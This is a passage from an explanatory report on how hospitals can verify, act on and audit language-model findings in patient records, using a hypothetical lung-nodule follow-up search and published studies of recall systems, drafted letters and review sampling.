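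The hospital should instead ask for facts that the reviewer can find only by searching the record. Fox and colleagues' experiments with models support this idea. In their best conventional check, a model gave an overall score, which caught 8.3% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the correct notes. A method that first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. It still missed most of the faulty notes, and Fox and colleagues did not test it on human reviewers, but specific checks should be easier for people too.

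Before accepting a flag in the nodule search, the reviewer could enter the date of the patient's latest chest scan, name the outside records they searched, and confirm that they looked for a refusal or another reason to skip the follow-up. If this adds 30 seconds per record, it would add about 15 hours for all 1,850 records, much less time than a second reading of the rejected records would take.

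## Contacting patients and acting on confirmed findings

Reviewers in the nodule search accepted 1,063 findings, 190 of them wrongly. Before contacting these patients, staff should check that each scan is still due and that there is no reason not to contact the patient. Someone then has to take clinical responsibility, choose how to reach the patient and write the message. The hospital also needs to record where the finding came from and what happened afterwards.

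### Checking the record again before contact

A finding can match its source and still lead to the wrong action if a later result changed the plan. For example, after a doctor removes polyps during a colonoscopy, the date of the next colonoscopy depends partly on pathology results that arrive later. According to *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis of Colonoscopy and Histopathology*, departures from the guidelines often occur because nobody updates the interval after these results arrive. A reviewer who looked only at the colonoscopy report would confirm the old date. In the nodule search, a specialist may have compared the CT with older images, called the nodule stable and cancelled the repeat scan.

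Staff may also find a reason not to contact the patient. *The FIND Program*, the nurse-run scheme described earlier, lists several: the patient or doctor decided against the scan, they chose surgery instead, or the patient moved away or went to another hospital.

Some patients due to be contacted will have died. Healio's *Nearly 20% of deceased patients listed as alive in electronic health record* (2023) reports that researchers found 676 dead patients listed as alive in one Californian health system's records. The system had sent more than 900 letters about overdue preventive care to such patients. *Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased* explains that deaths go unrecorded because many people die outside hospitals and nobody systematically passes the information on. It adds that continued outreach may be insensitive to the family. California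 has fuller death data but, according to UCLA Health, releases it only for law enforcement or fraud prevention. A hospital should therefore use whatever death data it can get, and let a relative stop all outreach with a single call.

Exclusions can also be wrong. *Diabetic eye screening*, a British list of incidents, describes a person who opted out for three years and received no invitation after that period ended. Staff recorded another person as ineligible because of blindness in both eyes without making the appropriate checks, and an audit found that this person should have been invited. Each exclusion therefore needs a reason, a source and, if temporary, an end date. If a patient declined, the record should state whether they refused this scan or all future ones.

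A hospital shouldn't copy exclusion lists from research when deciding which patients to contact. *Psychosocial predictors of hereditary cancer genetic testing motivation in untested individuals* sensibly excluded people who had already had a genetic test or had an appointment for one. It also excluded people who did not communicate in English or had no phone or internet access. A hospital needs to reach this second group through an interpreter or by letter.

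### Who takes responsibility

Every patient on the list needs a named clinician who will answer questions, order the scan and read the result. The doctor who ordered the original CT may have worked in the emergency department and never seen the patient again, so the hospital can't assume that doctor will take this on.

In the trial described in *Sequential choice vs colonoscopy outreach for colorectal cancer screening*, regional physician leads sign colonoscopy orders in bulk, and each order names the patient's primary care doctor as the authorising provider. Patients learn that their own doctor has ordered the procedure. Bulk signing saves thousands of signatures, but a primary care doctor may get a call about an order they never considered. The hospital should tell these doctors about the orders before the letters go out and agree with them who will act on the results.

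The trial also contacts patients in batches of about 4,000 every two months to limit the burden on clinics. The nodule search needs a similar limit. Suppose 600 of the 1,063 patients turn out to need a scan and the CT department can do 40 extra scans a week. The hospital should contact about 70 patients a week for 15 weeks, starting with those whose nodules are most worrying. If it contacts everyone at once, hundreds of people will be told they need a scan and then wait months for it.

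### Phone, letter or text message

*Chatbot Outreach in Value-Based Preventive Care* (Chacko, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of contacting patients at Northwell Health in New York. Insurers had identified the patients as overdue for screening, check-ups or other preventive care. Across 50,145 cases of overdue care between 2021 and 2023, phone calls led to higher completion than automated text messages in most groups and years. Texts did better only for diabetes care in 2023.

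Staff chose the contact method according to their capacity, so the groups may have differed from the start. Patients who got several kinds of message had typically not responded to the first, which makes this approach look worse than it is. The analysis also excluded failed deliveries, such as messages to a wrong number, so it can't show which method reaches the most people.

Still, a call suits the nodule search because the nurse can ask questions and correct a mistake immediately. If nobody answers after a few attempts, the hospital can send a letter. Other people may see a text message or hear a voicemail, so these should only ask the patient to call back.

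### Two ways to write the same letter

Suppose a CT report from March 2025 recommended another scan in September, and the hospital has no record of it. The first version of this invented letter treats the finding as a diagnosis:

> You have a suspicious lung nodule and have missed your follow-up scan. This could be lung cancer. Please book a chest CT immediately.

The second asks the patient to confirm the missing fact:

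> You had a chest CT at our hospital on 4 March 2025. The report recommended another scan in September 2025 to check a small spot on your lung. Most spots like this are harmless. We can't find the second scan in our records. Have you had a chest scan anywhere since March 2025, or decided with a doctor that you don't need one? Please call our nurse on the number below to let us know. If you still need the scan, she will help you book it. If you cough up blood or have new trouble breathing, get medical help straight away instead of waiting for the scan.

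The first letter blames the patient for missing a scan that they may have had elsewhere, and gives them no way to correct the hospital. It would frighten many of the 190 patients whom reviewers accepted by mistake, and might lead some of them to have a needless scan. The second letter contains only what staff can verify in the CT report, and describes the missing scan as a gap in the hospital's records. It is longer, but still tells patients why the hospital is writing.

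The nurse should also check the patient's answer, because someone who remembers "a chest scan" may have had an X-ray or a scan of the heart. The nurse should ask where and when the test took place, request the report and keep the case open until it arrives. If the patient doesn't reply, the finding remains unconfirmed and the hospital should try another way to reach them.

Researchers in Michigan used the same approach for genetic testing. According to *Predictors of Genetic Testing for Hereditary Cancer in Qualified Individuals*, people first filled in a detailed survey of their family history of cancer. The team then phoned and emailed those who met the criteria for genetic testing to ask whether they had already been tested.

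### Letters drafted by a model

A model can write a bad letter about a correct finding, so a drafted message needs its own check. Diao, Zhao and Liu (2026) tested this in *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support*, using Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The model wrote 188 answers and explanations for constructed cases of bladder cancer. Two specialist nurses independently judged how much editing each draft needed, and a doctor settled disagreements and decided on high-risk cases.

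| Subject of the draft | Drafts | No edit | Minor edit | Major edit or withheld | Nurses disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 56 | 0% | 78.6% | 21.4% | 10.7% |
| Pathology results | 42 | 9.5% | 54.8% | 35.7% | 28.6% |
| Biomarkers | 36 | 0% | 58.3% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| What to do about symptoms | 54 | 5.6% | 63.0% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| All | 188 | 3.7% | 64.9% | 31.4% | 25.5% |

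The pathology drafts are most like letters about confirmed findings, because the model received the correct results, such as tumour grade and stage, in structured form. Still, 16 of these 42 drafts were vague or incomplete about the risk, 12 gave incomplete next steps, and 5 recommended treatment, which was outside the model's task. Among 16 cases with signs of a dangerous immunotherapy side effect, 11 drafts needed major edits or were unfit to send. The nurses' most common edit across all the drafts was to simplify the language.

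Larger models did much better. Two of GPT-5.5's 42 drafts for the pathology cases (4.8%) needed a major edit or a rewrite. If that rate held, staff would have to find and fix nearly 50 of every 1,000 letters.

The study can't show whether nurses would correct or withhold every unsafe draft, because Diao and colleagues assumed that they would. The 100% listed for recognition of warning signs after nurse review depends on this assumption, which is optimistic given that physicians in the experiment described earlier missed two thirds of the errors in drafted replies. The team also sent no messages to patients, so the study contains no evidence of how well patients would have understood them.

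*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of model-drafted replies to patients. In one study with simulated cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts risked severe harm or death. In three studies of live use, clinicians initially used only 12% to 20% of the drafts. In another study, access to drafts increased the time physicians spent reading and did not change the time they spent replying. These studies used older models, and answering a patient's question is harder than writing a reminder, so the figures may not apply to outreach letters.

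For the nodule search, the hospital can use one letter template instead of having a model write each letter. A nurse, a lung specialist and a few patients can approve the template, and software can insert the name, dates and phone number from the confirmed finding. Staff then check those few details instead of reading 1,000 different texts. If the hospital uses a model, for example to answer a patient's reply, a nurse should check every fact in the draft against the record and make sure the draft includes the right warning signs and no new diagnosis.

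A legally required notice about AI can be brief. In another study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 1,455 people rated replies to invented patient messages. They were slightly less satisfied when told AI was involved, and they preferred the shortest notice.

### When a finding could change treatment

A nurse can call about an overdue scan before every fact is certain, because the patient can correct a mistake before anything happens to them. But if a finding could change the patient's treatment, the clinician has to verify it before anyone suggests to the patient that their medicine may be wrong.

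Suppose a model finds an old letter that records a stomach bleed while the patient was taking aspirin, and a reviewer confirms the passage. The patient is taking aspirin again because of a stent in a heart artery. If a clerk calls to ask whether the patient knows that aspirin once caused a bleed, the patient might stop taking it that evening and risk a clot in the stent.

The prescriber should first read the original letter and check whether the cardiologist knew about the bleed when restarting aspirin, then look at the current drug list and recent blood tests. After that, they can ask what the patient actually takes and whether the patient has had any bleeding since. Whoever asks these questions must be able to advise the patient on the answers.

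Until the prescriber decides, the software should show the finding as an open question, with the source attached. It shouldn't prepare an order that the prescriber can sign with one click, since this would encourage them to skip the check. The hospital should set a deadline for the decision and name a substitute prescriber, because a finding that could prevent a serious bleed shouldn't wait while the prescriber is away.

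### Recording where a finding came from

Once a finding is in the medical record, other clinicians may use it without knowing that a model extracted it. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston addressed this problem when it moved to a new record system. *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow at scale* (Mohapatra, Porth and colleagues, 2026) describes how the center used GPT-4 Turbo to read letters and scanned reports and find when each patient's next colonoscopy was due. The team processed 118,181 records and loaded the resulting dates into the new system, each with a short note that marked the date as "AI-extracted", gave the type and date of the source document, and ended with "please confirm".

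Nobody confirmed every date individually before the upload. The team compared samples with clinicians' answers and searched the rest for implausible values, such as intervals of more than ten years. On 326 notes set aside for testing, the model had a positive predictive value of 87% and a sensitivity of 92%. In one letter that didn't recommend a colonoscopy, it recorded "clinic follow-up in 3 months" as a colonoscopy due in three months. The note depends on the next doctor who opens the record to do the review.

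Using the model may still have been better than the original plan to use default intervals, more than 70% of which would have been longer than the patient needed. But the note works only if people read it. If the hospital later sends automatic reminders, the software will use the date without the note. The date's status therefore belongs in a coded field, with values such as "extracted by a model", "confirmed by a reviewer" and "reported by the patient", so that software can exclude unconfirmed dates.

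Recording where a finding came from also helps people trace errors. According to Nolan, the London man with the false diabetes diagnosis discovered the cause because the entry was labeled "generated by Annie AI". The entry also gave its source as a "Health Hospital" in "Health City", which doesn't exist, so anyone who had tried to open the original document would have become suspicious.

When staff find such an error, they should correct the entry and also use its stored origin to look for other findings from the same document, copies in later notes, and letters or appointments that resulted from it. In London, this search would have included the invitation to eye screening.

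### Following patients until the case is closed

The hospital should give every confirmed finding a final status, such as "scan completed", "patient declined", "done elsewhere, report received" or "not reached". The next table shows invented results for the nodule search after six months.

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,063 |
| Removed by the last check before contact | 63 |
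| Contact attempted | 1,000 |
| Reached | 840 |
| Had the scan elsewhere or declined it | 180 |
| Undecided | 60 |
| Scan booked | 600 |
| Scan completed | 520 |

The hospital could report a completion rate of 87% (of booked scans), 62% (of patients reached) or 49% (of confirmed findings). It should report the counts at every stage, because each rate omits or miscounts a different group of patients. The 87% rate omits the 160 patients whom nobody reached, some of whom may need the scan most. In the 49% rate, patients who had already had the scan count as failures.

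### The Shenzhen recall system

Longgang Central Hospital in Shenzhen runs a recall system on a much larger scale. *An AI-Powered Precision Patient Tracking System for Interdepartmental Patient Identification and Recall* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in nine departments between March 2025 and September 2026. Each department sets its own criteria, such as a threshold for a blood test or a change from an earlier result. The software searches test results, imaging findings and notes, using a language model to interpret the text. It then assigns each patient it finds to a department and a case manager.

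The case manager reviews the information and decides whether to recall the patient. Staff then contact confirmed patients by phone, text message or the hospital's WeChat account. The system links these contacts to later outpatient visits.

| Department | Assigned by the system | Confirmed for recall | Share confirmed | Returned | Share of recalled patients who returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
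| Cardiothoracic surgery | 5,733 | 1,453 | 25.3% | 219 | 15.1% |
| General surgery | 6,231 | 646 | 10.4% | 187 | 28.9% |
| Respiratory and critical care | 19,000 | 818 | 4.3% | 197 | 24.1% |
| Thyroid, breast and vascular surgery | 7,771 | 6,357 | 81.8% | 2,296 | 36.1% |
| Urology | 15,829 | 10,107 | 63.9% | 1,697 | 16.8% |
| Cardiology | 5,796 | 559 | 9.6% | 109 | 19.5% |
| Endocrinology | 8,041 | 6,087 | 75.7% | 1,001 | 16.4% |
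| Infectious diseases | 6,579 | 4,820 | 73.3% | 967 | 20.1% |
| Nephrology | 34,640 | 19,582 | 56.5% | 2,852 | 14.6% |
| Total | 109,620 | 50,429 | 46.0% | 9,525 | 18.9% |

The case managers turned down 59,191 assignments (54%), but a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the model was wrong. If the respiratory department's criteria cover every lung nodule, for example, the model could read every report correctly and the case manager would still reject patients who have tiny nodules, already have an appointment or are under treatment elsewhere. A case manager can also reject a patient who does need care. The 81.8% approval rate in the thyroid, breast and vascular department may reflect well-chosen criteria or a case manager who approves almost everything.

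Liao and colleagues suggest that differences in criteria, patients and clinical needs may explain the range, but their data can't separate these causes. A hospital can avoid this problem by having reviewers choose a reason for each rejection. Rejections marked "the finding is wrong" are counted as model errors, and those marked "the finding is right but the patient needs no action" are a reason to change the criteria.

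The paper doesn't report an audit of unflagged patients, a second review of the case managers' decisions, or a count of all the patients who should have been recalled. Readers therefore can't calculate the system's sensitivity from its results or tell how many of the 50,429 confirmations were correct.

Of the 9,525 patients who returned, 90.2% came from a department other than the one responsible for the next step. This fits the system's purpose of catching findings such as a kidney problem in a surgical patient's blood test. However, the assignment rules partly determine this share, and some of the patients might have reached the right department anyway.

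For the same reason, the return visits don't show that the system improved anyone's health. The hospital had no comparable records from before the system, so nobody knows how many patients would have returned without a call. The team counted any return to the responsible department after the recall, with no time limit, so departments that started earlier had longer to record returns. A visit also doesn't show that the patient completed the tests, started treatment or benefited from it. The paper doesn't report what happened to the 40,904 recalled patients who didn't return.

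Liao and colleagues also compared departments that had started using the system with those that hadn't yet. The number of patients seen monthly changed by −2.5% (95% confidence interval −11.2% to 7.0%). The 9,525 returns equal only about 3% of the departments' usual patient numbers, so this comparison could have missed the increase even if the system had caused every return. The comparison also ends in September 2025, before nephrology, which accounts for 30% of the returns, began using the system.

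Clinic capacity also matters. The system assigned the nephrology department almost 2,900 patients a month, although its clinic typically saw 1,800. If everyone confirmed for recall had come, the clinic would have had about 1,600 more patients a month.

### Other programs that contacted patients

Most other programs select patients with fixed rules rather than a language model, but they face the same questions after selection. In the BRIDGE trial, software searched coded family histories for people who might need genetic testing for hereditary cancer. A genetic counselling assistant at each site then verified the family history and other criteria, according to *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services*. The software needed details such as which relative had which cancer and at what age, as *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation* explains.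 The assistants could remove people who didn't qualify, but never saw people whose family histories were too incomplete for the software to select them.

Researchers have used language models to find participants for clinical trials. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* describes RECTIFIER, a system that checked patients' notes for a heart failure trial. It was 97.9% to 100% accurate on 13 eligibility criteria, compared with 91.7% to 100% for study staff. These accuracy figures don't show how many more patients joined the trial.

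*Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines for the Management and Follow-Up* summarises a program in which a nurse notified doctors of overdue lung nodule scans. Proper follow-up rose from 422 of 1,202 patients (35%) before the program to 465 of 632 (74%) afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes at the hospital may explain part of the increase.

Another program in the same review had a result closer to a health benefit. Radiologists tagged suspicious reports, software forwarded these to a team of specialists, and a coordinator made sure the team reviewed each case. The odds of an early-stage lung cancer diagnosis were 24% higher with the program (95% confidence interval 9% to 41%). Early diagnosis can save lives, but some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, so this result doesn't establish how many patients benefited.

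## Looking for missed cases and deciding whether review can be reduced

Following up with contacted patients doesn't help a hospital find the 100 overdue patients the model never flagged. Validation before launch gives a rough estimate of how many patients the model misses, but that number can change whenever the model or the notes change. The hospital therefore has to keep looking for missed cases as long as it runs the search.

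### Random samples of unflagged records

The most direct way to look for missed cases is to have reviewers read a random sample of the unflagged records in full. In the nodule search, 100 of the 18,150 unflagged records (0.55%) are missed cases. A random sample of 300 would take 20 hours to read at four minutes per record. On average, reviewers would find fewer than two missed cases, and there is about a 19% chance they would find none (0.9945^300 ≈ 0.19).

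The *rule of three* estimates how high the true error rate could still be when a sample contains no errors. If something has not happened in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*, as long as *n* is more than 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

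The rule follows from the chance of a clean sample. If the true miss rate is π, that chance is (1 − π)^n. The upper limit is the rate at which it drops to 5%, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives as

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the result is close to 3/*n*. Finding no missed cases in a sample of 300 is therefore still consistent with a miss rate of 1%, or about 180 patients. In that case the model's sensitivity would be 83%, not 90%.

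| Unflagged records read | Hours | Chance of finding none of the 100 missed patients | Missed patients still possible after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 57% | 545 |
| 300 | 20 | 19% | 180 |
| 600 | 40 | 3% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 67 | 0.3% | 55 |

A research team ran into this problem when it used a model to screen papers for *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026). The team sampled 60 papers that the model had rejected with medium confidence, looked more closely at nine of them, and found none that were relevant. By the rule of three, up to 5% of the group could still have been relevant. The team then checked the rest of the group and found 12 relevant papers.

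The rule also works only if reviewers recognise every missed case they read. If they overlook half, the miss rate could still be 2%, or about 360 patients, even when they find no missed cases in a sample of 300. Reviewers may also agree too readily with whatever they are shown. In *One note in three*, two raters accepted 45 of 46 alleged errors in AI-written notes, including all 13 that an automated panel had already dismissed. Mixing flagged and unflagged records, as suggested earlier, also helps here, especially if the hospital adds some known missed cases.

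Sampling is more efficient where missed cases are more common. In the earlier example, 3,000 of the unflagged reports mentioned a nodule, and these included 80 of the 100 missed patients. Reviewers who read a sample of 300 of these reports would find about eight missed patients, with about a one in 5,000 chance of finding none. The hospital should still read a smaller sample of the other unflagged reports, which include the remaining 20 missed patients.

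No sample of unflagged records will include a patient whose CT report never reached the model, for example because a file failed to load. To detect missing reports, the hospital can compare the number of reports in the radiology system with the number the model processed.

### Billing codes and referral lists

The hospital can also compare the unflagged patients with lists it keeps for other purposes. For example, it can search for patients with a billing code for a lung nodule but no bill for a later chest CT. A computer can run this search on all 18,150 patients, so reviewers only need to read the records of the patients it finds.

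Codes leave out many patients, as the study of women with ovarian cancer showed. If nobody coded the nodule, this comparison won't find the patient. It will also pick out some patients who had their scan at another hospital.

*A chart review process aided by natural language processing* (2025) describes how to estimate sensitivity from such comparisons. The method groups patients by which sources contain evidence of the condition, then samples charts from each group. But the paper's version used simple text matching to decide which records were negative, so it could wrongly count a record with unusual wording as a correct negative.

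A hospital can run a narrower test using a lung clinic's referral list. Most patients on it aren't overdue, because a doctor has already acted, but the hospital can check whether the model identified the recommendation in their CT reports. This will probably overestimate the model's performance, since clearly worded recommendations are easier for both doctors and models to detect.

When the model disagrees with an existing list of cases, the list may be wrong. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026) tested a model that looks for reportable cancers in pathology reports. Compared with the existing labels, the model seemed to miss 478 of them in 418,516 reports. The researchers reread 30 of the 478 and found nothing reportable in 26. The other four were real misses, all rare cases. Someone therefore has to read the record before the hospital counts a patient as missed.

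### A second model

A second model can read every unflagged record for little money, but it won't find the patients whom both models miss, who were 60 of the 100 in the earlier example. Even a second run of the same model can help. The climate researchers reran their model on 2,497 rejected papers and found 25 relevant ones, but the rerun missed the 12 that their later check found.

Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, had a model grade a chatbot's answers to surgical patients' questions at the Mayo Clinic. The model accepted 35 of the 357 answers that physicians considered wrong and rejected 50 of the 928 they considered correct. These errors largely cancelled out, so the model's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy (71.1%) was close to the physicians' (72.2%). This suggests that a second model is better at estimating an overall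 error rate than at judging the answer given to a particular patient. The chatbot and the grading model were both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may have shared some errors.

Another option is to recheck the model's least certain negative answers. *VERGE* (Hooman, 2026) tested this in a search of clinical notes for symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer. Of 571 uncertain negative answers, 53 (9.3%) were missed cases, a far higher share than the 0.55% in the nodule search. But a targeted review recovered only 5 of the 53 and added 35 false positives. The change in sensitivity suggests that the 53 were only about a quarter of all the cases the model missed, so the rest were presumably among its more confident negative answers.

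### Tracing back from late diagnoses

When a patient receives a late diagnosis of lung cancer, the hospital can look for an earlier CT report that recommended follow-up and find out what went wrong. The search may have left out the report, the model may have missed the recommendation, a reviewer may have rejected a correct flag, or staff may have failed to reach the patient. Reviewing late diagnoses can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

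It is also slow, and it can't measure the miss rate. If 10% of the 100 missed patients had lung cancer, doctors would eventually diagnose about ten, some of them at other hospitals. If the risk were 0.4%, as among the unscanned Danish patients, they would probably diagnose none. A year without late diagnoses is therefore weak evidence that the model misses few patients.

### What to track after launch

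*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford Medicine monitors seven automated tasks, such as finding patients who may be suitable for hospice care. The team counts processed records and failed requests, asks clinicians whether they agree with the model, and tracks what happens to the patients. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions, and 20% of the patients they confirmed got a referral. These figures cover only patients the model flagged, so they can't show how many it missed. The team has no agreement figures for some tasks because it launched them before it consistently collected feedback.

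Voluntary feedback is likely to be sparse. Only about 5% of the people who used Stanford's chat tool rated its answers, so reviewers should have to record a decision for every finding.

The rejection rate is the easiest figure to track. In the nodule search, reviewers rejected 787 of 1,850 flags, or 43%. At that rate, reviewers who check 200 flags a week should reject between 71 and 99 in most weeks. More rejections may mean the model has got worse, while fewer may mean it has improved or reviewers have started to accept flags too readily. To tell which, the hospital can have a second person read some of the same records each month, track how often the two reviewers agree, and plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

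The hospital should also compare missed cases between patient groups. As before launch, this requires extra records. If one patient in ten needs an interpreter, a random sample of 300 includes only about 30 such patients. Even if the sample contains no missed cases, the miss rate among these patients could still be almost 10%. Combining samples from several months would help.

### When to validate again

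The hospital should repeat its validation when it changes the model version or the prompt, when clinicians start using a new note template, and before it extends the search to another site. Shah and colleagues rerun their tests whenever a vendor updates or withdraws a model. They also periodically re-extract the data of some test patients to detect changes in the notes or faults in data retrieval.

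A new model can make different errors from the old one even when their average accuracy is the same. De Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested five models at a Brazilian university hospital in *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes*. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The table shows the results for two of the models on cardiology notes.

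| Item | GPT-4o mini | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 items | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Hypertension | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Heart failure | 0.69 | 0.84 |

If the hospital replaced GPT-4o mini with Qwen-32B, it would identify heart failure more accurately but hypertension less accurately.

A change of department can matter just as much. At the same hospital, GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy for hypertension was 0.81 in cardiology notes and 0.62 in infectious disease notes. Three of the five models missed hypertension in one note even though it contained both the local abbreviation and the full Portuguese term, which the prompt also listed.

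The hospital can reuse its labelled test records after a change of model or prompt, but it has to label new records after a change of template or site, because the old ones don't contain the new wording.

### An example of a stopping rule

The hospital should decide in advance which results would make it pause the search. Suppose it searches 20,000 new reports every quarter with similar results, and reviewers read 300 of the 3,000 unflagged reports that mention a nodule, normally finding about eight missed patients. The hospital could adopt this rule:

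> If reviewers find 14 or more missed patients, or if any missed patient comes to serious harm, we pause new searches and read the other 2,700 reports. We restart only after we find the cause and the model passes a new validation.

If the number of missed patients in this group were still 80, reviewers would find 14 or more of them in about one quarter in 40. If the number doubled to 160, they would do so about 75% of the time. With a threshold of 11, the hospital would detect a doubling more than 90% of the time, but it would have a false alarm in about one quarter in six. Each false alarm would mean reading the other 2,700 reports, which takes 180 hours.

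### The case for checking every finding

Some clinicians believe that a person should check every AI output that affects care. In Utah, this view conflicts with a plan to reduce review in stages. Since January 2026, the state has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Renewing a prescription is different from extracting a finding, but the arguments about review are much the same.

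Healthesystems describes three phases of physician review for prescription renewals. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5% to 10% each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the system's approvals and with its denials. Checking denials can reveal patients whom the system wrongly turned away, much as checking unflagged records can reveal missed cases.

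In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, the physician and legal scholar Daniel Aaron points out that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician can judge whether the drug is the cause.

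Aaron's point is a good reason for review even when the model is accurate, because a clinician may notice a problem that nobody asked the model about. A nurse who opens a record to check for a lung scan might see that the patient is now too ill to benefit from one. But reviewers can only catch such problems if they read the record and not just the source quote.

The first results from Utah are encouraging but limited. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over five months, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician didn't approve a renewal, a second reviewed it with more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. If the other 3% were mistakes, about 30 of every 1,000 second-phase renewals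 would reach the pharmacy before a physician questioned them.

The sample was small and the company's own physicians did the reviews, though the state has begun an independent review. In an earlier update, after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. All these results come from the phase in which a physician authorises every renewal, so they can't show how safe the later phases would be.

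### The case for less review

Those who want less review point out that people make mistakes too. Garza and colleagues found an average error rate of 6.57% for manual abstraction. In a recent study by Schwartz and colleagues, for example, two reviewers independently read the notes of 26 patients who had received low-dose radiation for arthritis, then settled their differences. Microsoft Copilot extracted the same scores from the notes.

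| Score | Exact matches | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pain, from 0 to 10 | 72 of 78 (92%) | 6 differed by one or two points |
| Improvement, from 0 to 4 | 49 of 52 (94%) | 3 differed by one category |

Copilot also found a pain score that the reviewers had missed in a follow-up note. This shows that two careful readers can overlook a score. It doesn't show that the model is more accurate than they are, because the study used the reviewers' agreed answers as its reference standard. Copilot invented none of the 130 scores. By the rule of three, the long-run rate of invented scores could still be as high as 2.3%, and possibly higher because the scores came from only 26 patients.

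The errors were small enough for a study of average pain. They could matter if a clinic called every patient with a score of 7 or more, since a one-point error would then change whether some patients got a call. The model's task was also easier than finding a rare remark about family history, because doctors routinely record pain scores. Schwartz and colleagues expect that a fully autonomous system would need robust validation and probably periodic audits.

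Another argument for less review is that staff time limits how many patients a hospital can reach. Suppose the hospital has 60 hours for the nodule search. At four minutes per record, reviewers can check 900 of the 1,850 flagged records. The other 950 include about 462 overdue patients, who have to wait. If the hospital contacted all 950 without review, it would reach these 462 and needlessly contact 488 others. By the earlier weights, that is much better than contacting none of the 950.

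Reducing review doesn't always help more patients. One of Stanford's tools identifies patients who could move to a less intensive unit, which saves staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day, or roughly four hours of work. Shah and colleagues say that the time saved doesn't directly lead to more work getting done. A hospital that wants to reach more patients therefore has to assign someone to call them during those hours.

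### When sampling could replace full review

Reviewers who check a sample of flagged findings can estimate how many are wrong, but they correct only the ones they read. Sampling can therefore replace full review only if the hospital would be willing to act on every finding without review. The hospital can then use the sample to monitor whether doing so is still safe.

The nodule search doesn't meet this condition yet, because more than half of its flags are wrong. Suppose a better model still flags 900 of the 1,000 overdue patients but wrongly flags only 95 others, so that 90% of its flags are correct. Reviewers with the error rates assumed earlier would prevent 76 of the 95 needless contacts, but they would also reject 27 patients who are overdue. With the same weights, review would cause 540 units of harm and prevent 76. Sampling would be the better choice, even without counting the reviewers'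 time.

The hospital would also need to know that the model is accurate for each patient group, keep auditing unflagged records, and have enough staff to return to full review if the stopping rule requires it. Patients should be able to correct a mistake before it harms them, as they can when a nurse calls about a scan. The law must also allow reduced review, and the FDA's exemption for decision support and the Texas rule on records created with AI may make this difficult.

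These conditions are easiest to meet for a research database and for screening reminders, the two uses that didn't need individual review under the earlier calculation. The limits in the table come from the earlier comparison, which assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. The table uses the rule of three to show how large an error-free sample each limit requires.

| Use | Share of findings that must be correct | Clean sample needed | Main difficulty |
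|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic-testing invitation | 90% | 30 | The model may miss most of the people who qualify |
| Letter naming a suspected diagnosis | 97.5% | 120 | A false diagnosis can frighten the patient and spread to other notes |
| Change of medication | 98% | 150 | A mistake can injure the patient before anyone notices |

The hospital could soon show that the model's flags for genetic-testing invitations are reliable, but that wouldn't help the people it fails to flag. The time saved on reviewing flagged records would be better spent on the patient questionnaire suggested earlier.

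For a change of medication, even a model that is right 99% of the time would have only about a 22% chance of making no errors in a sample of 150. The hospital would need a larger sample and a limit on how many errors to accept. A model with an average accuracy of 98% could also make a few errors that might kill someone. To show that such errors affect fewer than one change in 1,000, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 changes without finding one. The vendor may well replace the model before then, and reviewers would have to start the count again.
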